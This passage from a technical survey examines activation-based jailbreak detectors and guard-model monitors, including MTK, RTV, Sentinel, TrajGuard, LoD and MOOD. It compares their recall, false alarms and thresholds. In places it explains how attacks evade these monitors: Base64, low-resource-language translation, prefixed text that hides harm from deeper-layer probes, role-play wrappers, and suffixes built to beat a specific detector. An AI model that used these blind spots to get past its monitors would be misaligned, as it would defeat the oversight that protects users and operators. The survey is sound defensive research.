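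Adding OR-Bench prompts to the training data reduced false alarms for all seven detectors, but six of them caught fewer attacks. SaP lost the most recall, even though it had hardly any false alarms before the change. The two-dimensional example shows how such a loss can arise. Suppose alarming-sounding harmless prompts form a cloud around (2.5,0), between the ordinary harmless prompts at (0,0) and the harmful ones at (4,0). The original line at 2 flags 69% of them. Moving the line to 3.25, halfway between the new cloud and the harmful one, lowers this to 23% but also lowers recall from 97.7% to 77%.

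The loss is avoidable. If the alarming-sounding prompts also differed from the harmful ones in the second coordinate, a slanted line could separate the two groups with fewer errors. SelfDefend's false alarms fell by half with no loss of recall, perhaps because a language model that reads the text can use more such differences. One-class detectors can also learn to accept these prompts, as T3 did after its developers refitted it on thousands of them.

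Zhang and colleagues' detector, MTK, flagged 2% of the alarming-sounding harmless prompts and caught 95% of the attacks. A quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts were alarming-sounding, so it is fairer to compare it with the other detectors after retraining, and MTK still performs well in that comparison. SmoothLLM matched MTK's false alarm rate but caught only 81% of attacks.

Training a detector on harmless prompts that contain alarming words doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms on other kinds of harmless prompt, such as harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. Mishra and colleagues' linear probe flagged most of those requests.

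### A score that reversed on JailbreakBench

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, tested a score based on the model's uncertainty about the next token. They convert activations into word scores, as HiddenDetect does, then turn the scores at each token into probabilities p(v) and calculate the entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is low when one continuation seems nearly certain and high when many seem possible. On Llama and Qwen, the score is the fraction of token-to-token steps at which entropy falls. If the entropies along a prompt were 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, entropy would fall at three of the four steps, so the score would be 0.75. On Gemma, where harmful prompts showed the opposite trend, the score is the fraction of steps at which entropy rises. The method needs no training apart from choosing whether to count falls or rises.

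The researchers compared three sets of harmful requests with two sets of ordinary harmless prompts, then with the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which have topics similar to those of harmful prompts. The table gives the mean AUROCs.

| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts | JailbreakBench's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 75.9% | 43.6% |

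JailbreakBench's harmless prompts usually scored as more harmful than its harmful ones. Examples include "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste" and a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. Some labels are debatable, such as the "harmless" label on a prompt asking for an email that gets a user to reveal their login credentials, but a few doubtful labels wouldn't cause a drop this large.

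Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the collapse to overlap between the two groups. But overlap alone would lower the AUROC only to about 50%, and on Llama and Qwen it fell to 35%. The score probably reflects some property, such as length or format, that is more pronounced in JailbreakBench's harmless prompts than in the harmful requests. On Llama, the score already had an AUROC of 93% at layer 4, where activations mostly reflect local wording. The highest entropy anywhere in the prompt also reached 93% at the first layer, and a maximum tends to be higher in longer prompts because they have more tokens. The researchers leave comparisons with length and topic to future work.

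They also say that the collapse doesn't imply more false alarms in typical use, because most users make routine requests. That may be true on average, but false alarms would repeatedly affect the same people, such as hospital staff who ask about waste or novelists who write about crime. The result is also weak evidence about recall on jailbreaks, since the harmful prompts were plain requests.

### When attacks are rare

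Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 0.1% are attacks. (The true share varies between services, so this figure is only an assumption.) A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Only about 8% of its alarms are real. In general,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and π is the share of prompts that are attacks. When attacks are this rare, precision depends mostly on f.

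A shift in harmless traffic can raise f even if the detector and the attacks stay the same. The table shows a small shift and a large one. In the small shift, 5% of harmless prompts come from an unfamiliar field, and the detector flags half of them.

| Harmless traffic | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
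| 5% from an unfamiliar field | 3.45% | 900 | about 34,500 | 2.5% |
| Large shift | 10% | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |

A person checking alarms would read about 12 for each real attack in the first case and 112 in the last. In the middle case, users from the unfamiliar field send 5% of the harmless prompts but trigger 72% of the false alarms. At JailDAM's rates on the harder benchmark, about one alarm in 380 would be real.

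For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their classifiers to a similar rate, 0.1%, but most of the research tests used a much higher rate, 5%.

False alarms do less harm if the operator sends flagged prompts to a second check instead of blocking them. If that check kept 90% of the real alarms and cleared 99% of the false ones, the first case would end with 810 real alarms and about 100 false ones. But this works only if the second check doesn't wrongly flag the same prompts as the first. SelfDefend, for example, flagged 55% of alarming-sounding harmless prompts before retraining. If it were the second check and all 9,990 false alarms were prompts of this kind, about 5,500 would remain.

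An operator could instead combine a one-class detector with a classifier and block only the prompts that both flag. The two tend to wrongly flag different harmless prompts, so this would remove many false alarms. But it would also let through the attack at (1,4) in the earlier example, which only the one-class detector catches.

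## Scores that combine distance from harmless with closeness to harmful

Blocking only the prompts that two detectors both flag reduces each detector's score to a yes or a no. Combining the scores keeps more information, so strong evidence from one detector can make up for weak evidence from the other. Researchers have subtracted one distance from another, searched for outliers among readings of harm, and added an outlier score to a classifier's score.

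### Subtracting one distance from another

Hua and colleagues use a contrastive score, a prompt's distance to harmless examples minus its distance to harmful ones. An unusual harmless prompt is far from both groups, so the two distances largely cancel. An attack that resembles known attacks is far from the harmless examples and close to the harmful ones, so it scores high.

They choose the layer using the near-identical prompt pairs described earlier. At each layer they measure how wide a gap a linear boundary can leave between the two groups, how much closer each prompt is to its own group than to the other, and how far apart the groups' centres are relative to their spread. They rescale and average the three measures. Across layers, this average had a correlation above 0.8 with the finished detectors' performance. Carefully matched pairs were not essential. With the unmatched prompts in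 the training set, the same procedure picked layers 16 to 18 of LLaVA instead of 14 to 16.

A small neural network then compresses each activation from 4,096 coordinates to 256. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L_dataset = Σ_same ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ + Σ_different max(0, m_d − ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖)

L_separation = max(0, m_s − ‖μ_harmless − μ_harmful‖)

The dataset loss pulls together prompts from the same dataset and pushes prompts from different datasets at least m_d apart. The separation loss pushes the average harmless prompt and the average harmful prompt at least m_s apart and has five times the weight of the dataset loss.

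Hua and colleagues think training the network to recognise datasets helps by preserving the variety among harmless prompts. Recognising datasets is also a shortcut that inflates many test results, but they tested on harmless datasets that the training data didn't include. AUROC on LLaVA fell from 98.8% to 92.4% without the dataset loss, and to 90.6% without the separation loss. The compression mattered most on InternVL, another open model that accepts images, where skipping it lowered AUROC from 95% to 81%.

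In the compressed space, a version called MCD treats each training dataset as a bell-shaped cluster and computes

s(z) = min D_harmless(z) − min D_harmful(z)

where each term is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster of that kind. The other version, KCD, takes the distance to the 50th-nearest harmless example minus the distance to the 50th-nearest harmful one. The training set had 1,000 examples of each.

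### Why the difference approximates a likelihood ratio

A one-class detector estimates how common activations like z are among harmless prompts. With harmful examples, a developer can also estimate how common they are among attacks, and compare the two:

Λ(z) = p(z | harmful) / p(z | harmless)

This is the likelihood ratio. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no detector with the same false positive rate has higher recall than one that flags the prompts with the highest Λ. For two bell-shaped clusters,

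log Λ(z) = ½(D_harmless² − D_harmful²) + ½ log(|Σ_harmless| / |Σ_harmful|)

The last term is zero if the clusters have the same shape. The ratio then favours "harmful" exactly when the prompt is closer to the harmful cluster, which is also when the contrastive score is positive.

In the earlier example with 4,096 directions, distance from the harmless centre alone gave an AUROC of only about 58%. The random variation that hid the attacks adds the same amount to both squared distances, so subtracting one from the other removes it and raises the AUROC above 99.9%, the same as for the best linear probe. When the clusters have the same shape, the difference of squared distances is itself a linear probe.

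MCD subtracts the distances without squaring them, which changes how it ranks prompts. A prompt at distance 5 from the harmless cluster and 3 from the harmful one scores 2, and so does a prompt at distances 3 and 1. But log Λ is 8 for the first prompt and 4 for the second. KCD has a similar problem because it uses the difference between the two neighbour distances, while the likelihood ratio depends on their ratio. Hua and colleagues describe their scores as rising and falling with the likelihood ratio, which is only roughly true. The approximation is best near a score of zero, so its error could matter more for an operator who sets a strict threshold.

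A more serious limit is that the lemma applies only to attacks drawn from the distribution the detector has learned, not to new kinds of jailbreak. The detectors missed most multi-turn attacks until their training data included a few.

### What the harmful examples added

The cleanest test of the idea is a modified version of JailDAM, to which Hua and colleagues added a second autoencoder trained on harmful inputs. They scored each prompt by the first autoencoder's reconstruction error minus the second's. The table compares this version with the original JailDAM and with their own detectors on the same benchmark.

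| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | CLIP embeddings | 78.9% | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder | CLIP embeddings | 91.5% | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| KCD | LLaVA, layer 16 | 97.7% | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | LLaVA, layer 16 | 98.6% | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| KCD | Qwen2.5-VL, layer 21 | 96.3% | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| MCD | Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | 98.1% | 98.2% | 24.2% |

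Harmful examples clearly made JailDAM better at ranking prompts. At the thresholds used, they mostly improved recall and barely reduced false alarms, although the contrastive score was meant to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar harmless inputs. Across the layers reported for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, MCD and KCD had false positive rates of about 10% to 25%.

The threshold seems to be a large part of the problem. Over 20 training runs on layer 16 of LLaVA, MCD's AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but its false positive rate had a standard deviation of 5.2 points and fell as low as 2.8%. The ranking of prompts was stable, but the scores of new harmless prompts moved relative to the threshold. Hua and colleagues had chosen the threshold that maximised a mix of accuracy and a measure that combines precision with recall, using prompts from the training datasets. They attribute the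 instability to training a network of about a million parameters on only 2,000 examples, and expect more data to reduce it.

The main comparison also leaves out an ordinary probe trained on the same LLaVA activations. Since the contrastive score is close to a linear probe in the simplest case, it's hard to tell how much of its success comes from the formula and how much from having labelled examples and a good layer.

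### Searching for outliers among readings of harm

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, use harm labels to decide what an outlier detector measures. Their method, LoD, starts with a linear probe at every layer, trained to separate safe requests from plainly unsafe ones. They keep the layers where the probe is at least 90% accurate on validation data. Each prompt then becomes a short list of probabilities:

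S = [C₁(e₁), C₂(e₂), …, C_L(e_L)]

where C_ℓ(e_ℓ) is the probability of harm according to the probe at layer ℓ. An autoencoder trained only on the lists from safe prompts tries to reconstruct each new list, and LoD flags prompts with a large reconstruction error.

The probes should give a harmless question on an unfamiliar topic a low probability of being unsafe at every layer, as they would any other harmless question. Its unfamiliarity would then have little effect on the score, though a detector fitted to raw activations would react to it. The training data contain no jailbreaks. Liang and colleagues trained the probes on 100 safe questions about images and 100 unsafe requests from AdvBench, which they paired with matching generated images. They trained the autoencoder on 320 safe questions. On average, the probabilities for jailbreaks fell between those for safe prompts and those for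 plain unsafe requests.

LoD's average AUROC over six attacks on images and text ranged from 97 to 98.4% across three models. Giving the autoencoder raw activations instead of harm probabilities caused the largest drop of any change tested, which is good evidence for using harm labels to build the space. The evidence for the autoencoder is weaker. Replacing it lowered AUROC to about 86 or 87%, but the replacement was a crude rule that flagged a prompt if any single layer's probability was unusually high. Comparing the autoencoder with an average of the layers' probabilities would have been a harder test.

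LoD again had high AUROCs but poor recall at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 49% of attacks on LLaVA, 76% on Qwen2.5-VL and 72% on CogVLM. It caught none of the attacks made with MML, which encrypts a request and has the model decode it using both the image and the text. Yet its AUROC for MML on LLaVA was 96%. At a threshold meant to flag 10% of harmless prompts, its results on the same attack were about the same as those of a detector that catches every attack. So nearly all the MML attacks must have scored above roughly 90% of harmless prompts but below the top 1%, which is close to the extreme case that makes AUROC misleading. However, the 1% threshold was based on about 100 harmless examples, so one or two unusual ones could have determined the result.

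### Adding an outlier score to a classifier

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, start with a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They add an outlier score to its output:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_outlier(x)

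To test whether this helps with new attacks, Feng and colleagues needed attacks that were new to the guard model. Existing guard models have had so much safety training that outsiders can't know what is new to them, so the researchers trained their own. They used a restricted set of 85,164 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming and lying about tool use. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution". When they had a language model search samples of the training data for the excluded behaviours, it usually reported them in under 1% of conversations, and most of those reports were mistaken.

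One of the outlier scores Feng and colleagues use is the Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations. Another is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations predicts the text. The weight λ has to bring the outlier score and the guard model's score to a similar scale, because the Mahalanobis distances are typically between 50 and 100 and the guard model's scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that doesn't lower recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they don't need examples of the new failures to set it.

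The table gives results for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Jailbreaks caught | Average recall, all seven failures | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 46.3% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 61.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 64.7% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 70.0% | 45.7% | 97.8% |
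| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | – | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Mahalanobis distance raised recall on jailbreaks by 9 to 22 percentage points for all six guard models in the study. Adding perplexity as well helped on four of the models, but on Gemma 2 27B it lowered recall from 62% to 52%.

The distance uses the guard model's activations at the last token of the conversation, which already includes the protected model's reply. It therefore does not directly measure how the protected model represents a prompt. Harm labels help here in much the same way as in LoD. When Feng and colleagues used activations from the original Gemma model, before its training as a guard, recall on jailbreaks was 50.0%, compared with 64.7% for the guard model. They suggest that the guard's training concentrates information about safety at the last token.

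That training can also erase differences that didn't matter for the labels. With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor caught under 2% of the conversations in which an assistant wrote insecure code, although nothing like them appeared in the guard model's training set. It also flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili text, so its distance scores had little to do with danger.

Training on more varied harmful examples might improve detection as much as adding an outlier score. On the smallest Gemma model, the guard alone caught 27.4% of jailbreaks, and adding both outlier scores raised this to 43.8%. Training the guard on the other six kinds of failure, without any jailbreaks, raised it to 44.1%. Feng and colleagues found that this variety helped with only some failures, so they argue against relying on it alone.

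The benefit of Mahalanobis distance also depended on the acceptable false positive rate. At 2%, it raised average recall over the seven failures from 44% to 56%, but at 0.5% the increase was only from 34% to 35%. A public chat service would need an even lower rate, so the headline results probably overstate how much the method would help there.

### What twenty Swahili examples changed

Feng and colleagues made the Swahili test by machine-translating harmless conversations of a familiar kind, so only the language was new. If 1% of a service's harmless traffic came in a language that the monitor almost always flagged, the overall false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 2%, and about half of the false alarms would come from that 1% of traffic.

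Twenty examples could fix most of this in a training set with tens of thousands of conversations, probably because the safe conversations hardly varied in the directions that distinguish Swahili from English. Suppose 60,000 harmless examples have a spread of 0.01 in some direction, and Swahili prompts lie 5 units away in that direction. Their Mahalanobis distance is 500. Adding 20 Swahili examples increases the spread to about 0.09, which cuts the distance to about 54.

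Average recall on the seven kinds of failure stayed at 44.8% after the change, but the test had no harmful prompts in Swahili. Once the outlier detector classifies Swahili as ordinary, catching Swahili attacks is mostly left to the guard model. Its perfect record on harmless Swahili doesn't show that it can catch them, since a guard model that couldn't process Swahili might have the same record. Translating requests into less common languages is a known way to disguise them, so a developer who adds harmless examples in a new language should probably add harmful ones too.

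### The plane example with combined scores

We can compare the contrastive score with a weighted sum in the two-dimensional example, where the harmless cloud is centred at (0,0) and the harmful cloud at (4,0). The contrastive score here is the distance from (0,0) minus the distance from (4,0). The weighted sum is (first coordinate − 2) + 0.3 × distance from (0,0). Each detector flags points that score above zero.

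| Prompt | Position | Contrastive score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (4,0) | 4.00 | 3.20 |
| Rare harmless prompt | (0,5) | −1.40 | −0.50 |
| Attack away from both clusters | (1,4) | −0.88 | 0.24 |
| Attack among harmless prompts | (1,1) | −1.75 | −0.58 |
| Even rarer harmless prompt | (0,7) | −1.06 | 0.10 |

The contrastive score does not flag the rare harmless prompt at (0,5), which the one-class detector flagged, but it misses the attack at (1,4). At a threshold of zero, it makes the same decisions as the original classifier. The weighted sum classifies both prompts correctly, but it flags the harmless prompt at (0,7). Neither score detects the attack at (1,1).

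The sum succeeds partly because its boundary is looser. It flags about 7% of ordinary harmless prompts, compared with 2.3% for the contrastive score. Lowering the contrastive threshold to −0.9 would also flag about 7%, and would catch the attack at (1,4) without flagging either rare harmless prompt. Moving a linear classifier's line far enough to catch that attack would flag at least 16%. The contrastive score does better than the linear classifier because the gap between the two distances shrinks as a prompt moves up and away from both clusters. The shrinking gap would also cause a false alarm on a very distant prompt at (0,9).

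The sum can also handle all five prompts except (1,1) if its weight is 0.27 instead of 0.3. But a developer could find that weight only if they already knew where the new attack and the rare harmless prompts lie. Feng and colleagues' rule for λ protects recall on familiar harm but doesn't limit false alarms from unfamiliar harmless prompts.

### Using outliers to find new attacks

An outlier score can also help a developer choose which prompts to learn from. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that guard models fall behind as attackers invent new methods. In the test it reports, Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plain unsafe prompts but only 12% of the same prompts encoded in Base64. The paper's guard model, built on the small language model GPT-2, uses outliers to trigger retraining.

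AdaptiveGuard first classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's activations to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt, and keeps the smaller of the two:

d(x) = min(d_safe(x), d_unsafe(x))

A large value means that the prompt resembles neither kind of training example. In the plane example, a plain harmful request at (4,0) would score zero, which is acceptable because the classifier can already handle it. The attack at (1,4) would score 4.1, but the rare harmless prompt at (0,5) would score 5, so this score doesn't distinguish new attacks from new kinds of harmless prompts.

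Yang and colleagues tested the outlier score on 1,050 attack prompts made with ten methods and 954 ordinary English prompts, both safe and unsafe. It caught 95.5% of the attacks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, which implies that it flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. The test was probably easier than it sounds, because the researchers had trained the guard model on prompts of under 100 characters. Many jailbreak templates are much longer, so length alone could make an attack look unusual. The researchers had also used 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection to train the model to separate ordinary inputs from outliers.

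Each prompt that the score flags triggers a small update, which trains a set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The guard model reached its best recall on a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same procedure. Attacks that used Base64 or translation into Zulu took longer. On ordinary prompts, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85% after the updates. Updating all the model's weights instead lowered it to 80%.

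However, every prompt used in these updates was a real jailbreak that the outlier score had correctly flagged. In actual use, some outliers would be harmless, and training on them as attacks would teach the guard model to block the people who sent them. For example, a service that gained its first Swahili-speaking users could start blocking Swahili. Someone would need to label the outliers before each update. This might take little work, since two updates were often enough for a new attack and 20 examples removed most of the Swahili false alarms in MOOD.

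## Following a prompt across layers and generated tokens

Most of the detectors described so far read one layer, which the developer has to choose in advance. Latent Guard and HiddenDetect read many layers but combine the readings into a single number, which hides which layers had a strong signal. Yet Kadali and Papalexakis found that jailbreaks differ most from harmless prompts at particular layers. A detector can instead keep the readings separate and classify the prompt from the whole series, or path.

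A path can run through the layers at one token, as in LoD's list of harm probabilities. It can also run through the tokens of the prompt at one layer, as in the entropy score that Nikolenko and colleagues tested, or through the tokens of the answer. Both outlier detection and learned harmful regions can be applied to paths. MTK and RTV detect unusual paths, while Sentinel and TrajGuard detect signs of harm along the path.

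### Ranking the nearest prompts at every layer

MTK (Manifold Trajectory Kinetics), the detector from Zhang and colleagues, compares each new prompt with a fixed bank of 1,600 reference prompts. Half are harmless: 300 from Dolly, 300 from Alpaca and 200 from OR-Bench that sound alarming. The other half are plain harmful requests from three public collections, with no jailbreaks among them.

At each layer, MTK takes the activation of the new prompt's last token, sorts the 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from it, and records the rank of the nearest harmless one. A rank of 1 means the closest reference prompt is harmless, while a rank of 120 means 119 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one. The table gives invented ranks for four prompts at eight layers of a 32-layer model.

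| Prompt | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompt | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alarming-sounding harmless prompt | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jailbreak | 2 | 6 | 40 | 120 | 95 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Plain harmful request | 3 | 25 | 90 | 210 | 260 | 240 | 230 | 250 |

The jailbreak's ranks in the middle layers distinguish it from a harmless prompt, but at layer 32 the two are indistinguishable. Zhang and colleagues found roughly this pattern in jailbreaks from AutoDAN, an automated search that produces readable prompts. These jailbreaks were closest to harmful requests at about layers 16 to 20 and moved closer to harmless prompts after about layer 22.

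In practice, MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts so that no single unusual reference prompt determines the result. The lowest possible value is 5.5, the average of 1 to 10.

MTK next fits an isolation forest of 500 random decision trees to the rank sequences of harmless prompts. Each tree splits the sequences at a random cutoff in a randomly chosen layer, then keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. An unusual sequence ends up alone after only a few splits, which gives it a high score. Every cutoff lies within the range of the harmless sample, so a rank of 120 raises the score no more than the highest rank in that sample would. A prompt scores highest when its ranks are extreme at many layers.

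Despite MTK's name, the forest doesn't use the order of the layers, so shuffling them the same way for every prompt would barely change detection. MTK therefore responds to ranks that are unusual for their layer, whether or not they rise and then fall. Reading every layer still helps because the developer doesn't need to know which layers will reveal an attack.

MTK combines the two approaches. The forest trains only on harmless sequences, but the ranks also need harmful prompts in the bank, because without them the nearest harmless prompt would always have rank 1. At any one layer, the ranks behave much like a contrastive score, because they depend on which group is closer, not how far away it is. In the two-dimensional example, the rare harmless prompt at (0,5) would get a low rank and pass. The attack at (1,4) would also get a low rank and pass, unless it was nearer the harmful prompts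 at another layer.

MTK's threshold is usually the 95th percentile of harmless prompts' scores. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation, computing the distances takes about 210 million multiplications, roughly 3% of what a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process one token. The bank takes up about 420 megabytes at two bytes per number.

Across ten attacks, MTK's average AUROC was 94.0% on Llama-2-7B, 94.4% on Llama-3-8B, 95.3% on Mistral-7B and 92.3% on Vicuna-7B. It ranked first among eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. Its recall on adversarial suffixes fell sharply at stricter thresholds, though less than HiddenDetect's:

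| False positive rate | MTK's recall | HiddenDetect's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 83% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% |

The last row is only a rough estimate if this test used the usual 500 harmless prompts, since 0.1% of 500 is half a prompt. But a public chat service needs a false positive rate of about 0.1%, and at that rate MTK would miss most suffix attacks.

In tests on Llama-2 and Llama-3, the detector had the highest AUROC when it used all the layers. The deeper half of the layers gave a higher AUROC than the shallower half. Using only the deeper half roughly halves the detector's computation and still works well.

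Detection performance also depends on the bank of reference prompts. On three attacks against Llama-2, the average AUROC was 84% with 200 reference prompts of each kind, 94% with 800 and 91% with 1,600. The researchers chose 800, which scored highest, so the headline results may be slightly optimistic. A bank with one harmless source and one harmful source averaged only 88%.

Two features of the tests may also make MTK look better than it is. All ten attacks started from requests in AdvBench, which also supplied 100 of the harmful reference prompts. The overlap probably explains little, because banks without AdvBench did about as well as banks that used it as their only harmful source. The choice of OR-Bench prompts may matter more. Zhang and colleagues kept only those that the protected model answered, arguing that no detector built on a model's activations could accept a prompt that the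 model treats as harmful. MTK's 2% false-alarm rate on alarming-sounding prompts therefore leaves out the prompts most likely to cause false alarms. The researchers also acknowledge that harmless role-play could still trigger false alarms.

### Fifteen similarities to the refusal direction

*Revisiting JBShield* introduces RTV (Representation Trajectory Verification), which describes each prompt by 15 numbers. The developer calculates a refusal direction r at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B from the difference between the average harmful and harmless prompts. For a new prompt, RTV computes

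F_ℓ,p = cos(r_ℓ, h_ℓ,p)

where h_ℓ,p is the activation at layer ℓ and token p, for each of the last five tokens. Three layers and five tokens give 15 similarities.

The developer then fits one cluster to the similarities of 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca and another to those of 100 plain harmful requests from HarmBench. The Ledoit-Wolf method stabilizes the covariance estimates. Like AdaptiveGuard, RTV scores a prompt by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer cluster. It flags only prompts that fit neither cluster, so, like JBShield, it lets plain harmful requests through.

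An invented example shows what a prompt's path across two layers can add. Suppose harmless prompts have an average similarity of 0.1 at both layer 18 and layer 32, while harmful prompts average −0.2 at layer 18 and −0.3 at layer 32, and every similarity varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. (*Revisiting JBShield* plots harmless prompts as positive, but reversing the sign wouldn't change the distances.) An attack with similarities of 0 at layer 18 and −0.2 at layer 32 is 3.3 standard deviations from the harmless average at layer 18 and 3.3 from the harmful average at layer 32. At each layer it could be an unusual member of one cluster, but the cluster is different at each layer. When both layers are combined, the attack is 10.5 standard deviations from the harmless average and 7.5 from the harmful one.

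The main test used 164 prompts from JB-GCG, a suffix attack that the same paper designed to evade JBShield. The median score was 7.1 for these attacks and 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful prompts. With a threshold of about 4.7, set to flag 5% of the harmless and plain harmful prompts combined, RTV caught all 164 attacks. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 133, or 81%. Because JB-GCG targeted JBShield, the test doesn't measure how well RTV works against an attacker who knows about RTV.

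On nine standard attacks, RTV caught an average of 90%, against 95% for JBShield. Results for individual attacks ranged from 58% to 100%. RTV used no jailbreak examples, while JBShield used 30 from each kind of attack. RTV calculates only 15 similarities from activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation per prompt. With as few as 20 calibration prompts of each kind, it caught at least 97% of the JB-GCG attacks.

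RTV's results owe less to the path through the layers than its name suggests:

| Layers | Tokens | JB-GCG attacks caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Last five | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| 25 | Last five | 68.9% | 94.6% |
| 32 | Last five | 95.1% | 98.7% |
| 18, 25 and 32 | Last one | 92.7% | 97.6% |
| 18, 25 and 32 | Last five | 100% | 99.5% |

Layer 18 alone caught 160 of the 164 attacks, and adding the other two layers caught only the remaining four. Using five tokens at layer 18 also worked better than using one token at all three layers. But most of the attacks were easy to catch, so the extra layers had little room to help. All the harmless prompts came from Alpaca, and RTV flagged 7% of the new ones at the main threshold. That rate could easily be higher for users' prompts, which are more varied.

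Zhang and colleagues' AutoDAN prompts drifted towards harmless prompts in the deeper layers, while the other paper's JB-GCG prompts moved towards harmful ones. These results conflict less than they appear to, because JB-GCG usually worked by changing activations at layer 18, and later layers may have partly undone the change. Still, a detector that looks for drift in only one direction would miss some attacks. An outlier detector avoids this problem because it requires data only on how ordinary prompts move.

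### Choosing layers with different blind spots

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues learn a harmful region that spans several layers. They train a small neural network, or probe, at every layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts. They then reword harmful prompts in 16 ways, such as turning them into questions, adding a role-play, or attaching a note before or after the request. For each rewording, they record how well each layer's probe detects it.

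On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, text placed before the request hid the harm from probes on the deeper layers but not from those on the early layers, while text placed after it mostly affected probes on the middle layers. No layer's probe reliably detected every rewording. Semantic wrappers such as role-play reduced the models' refusals by 41% but lowered the middle-layer probes' performance by only 6%.

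Their detector, Sentinel, uses these differences to choose its layers. It starts with the layer whose probe is most accurate and adds others in order of accuracy, skipping any whose probe has a pattern of successes and failures too similar to that of a probe already chosen. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. Sentinel joins the activations from these layers into one vector and trains a single classifier on it. Sentinel adds about 50 milliseconds per prompt, and preparing it for a 72-billion-parameter model takes under 20 minutes.

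Sentinel caught 91% of the jailbreak prompts in a collection called PIJ, compared with 72% for JBShield and 67% for HiddenDetect. PIJ contains only attacks, so this comparison does not measure false alarms. On a mixed set of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text, Sentinel classified 84% of examples correctly, but its AUROC was only 78% on Llama-3.1-8B and 60% on Qwen3-4B.

The training data are a likely reason. The harmful examples were 1,000 sexual image descriptions, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of scenes at home, written to match their structure. On Qwen3-4B, a probe could already separate the two groups well at the first layer after the embeddings, where activations mostly reflect individual words. Sentinel may therefore rely heavily on vocabulary. Catching most of PIJ with this training is impressive, but a fair test of reading several layers would also need harmless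 prompts in the same wrappers.

### Following the answer towards the harmful region

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of the same name that follows activations while the model writes its answer. This detector comes closest to measuring whether a jailbreak converges on a harmful region.

The developer first fits a harmless cluster and a harmful cluster at each of eight layers, using 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions. The clusters don't include harmful answers, because many models refuse to write them. The developer needs some jailbreaks to choose the eight layers, but not to fit the clusters.

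For each new token t, TrajGuard averages the activations of the last three tokens, compresses the result to 64 coordinates, and computes a contrastive score at each layer (distance to the harmless cluster minus distance to the harmful one). Individual tokens give noisy scores, so TrajGuard averages over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then over the eight layers. It adds the result, r̄_t, to a running score:

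p_t = 0.2 r̄_t + 0.8 p_{t−1}

The running score must stay at or above the threshold for three tokens in a row to raise an alarm. Suppose the threshold is 5 and r̄ jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there. The running score goes 2, 3.6, 4.9, 5.9, 6.7, 7.4, so the alarm comes at the sixth token. If r̄ returned to 0 after one token, the running score would peak at 2 and there would be no alarm.

When an alarm goes off, TrajGuard pauses the answer, and a language model judges whether the partial answer is safe, given the prompt. By default, the judge is the protected model itself, instructed to reply only that the answer is safe or unsafe. If the judge finds the answer unsafe, TrajGuard ends it. Otherwise, TrajGuard resets the running score to zero and the model continues writing.

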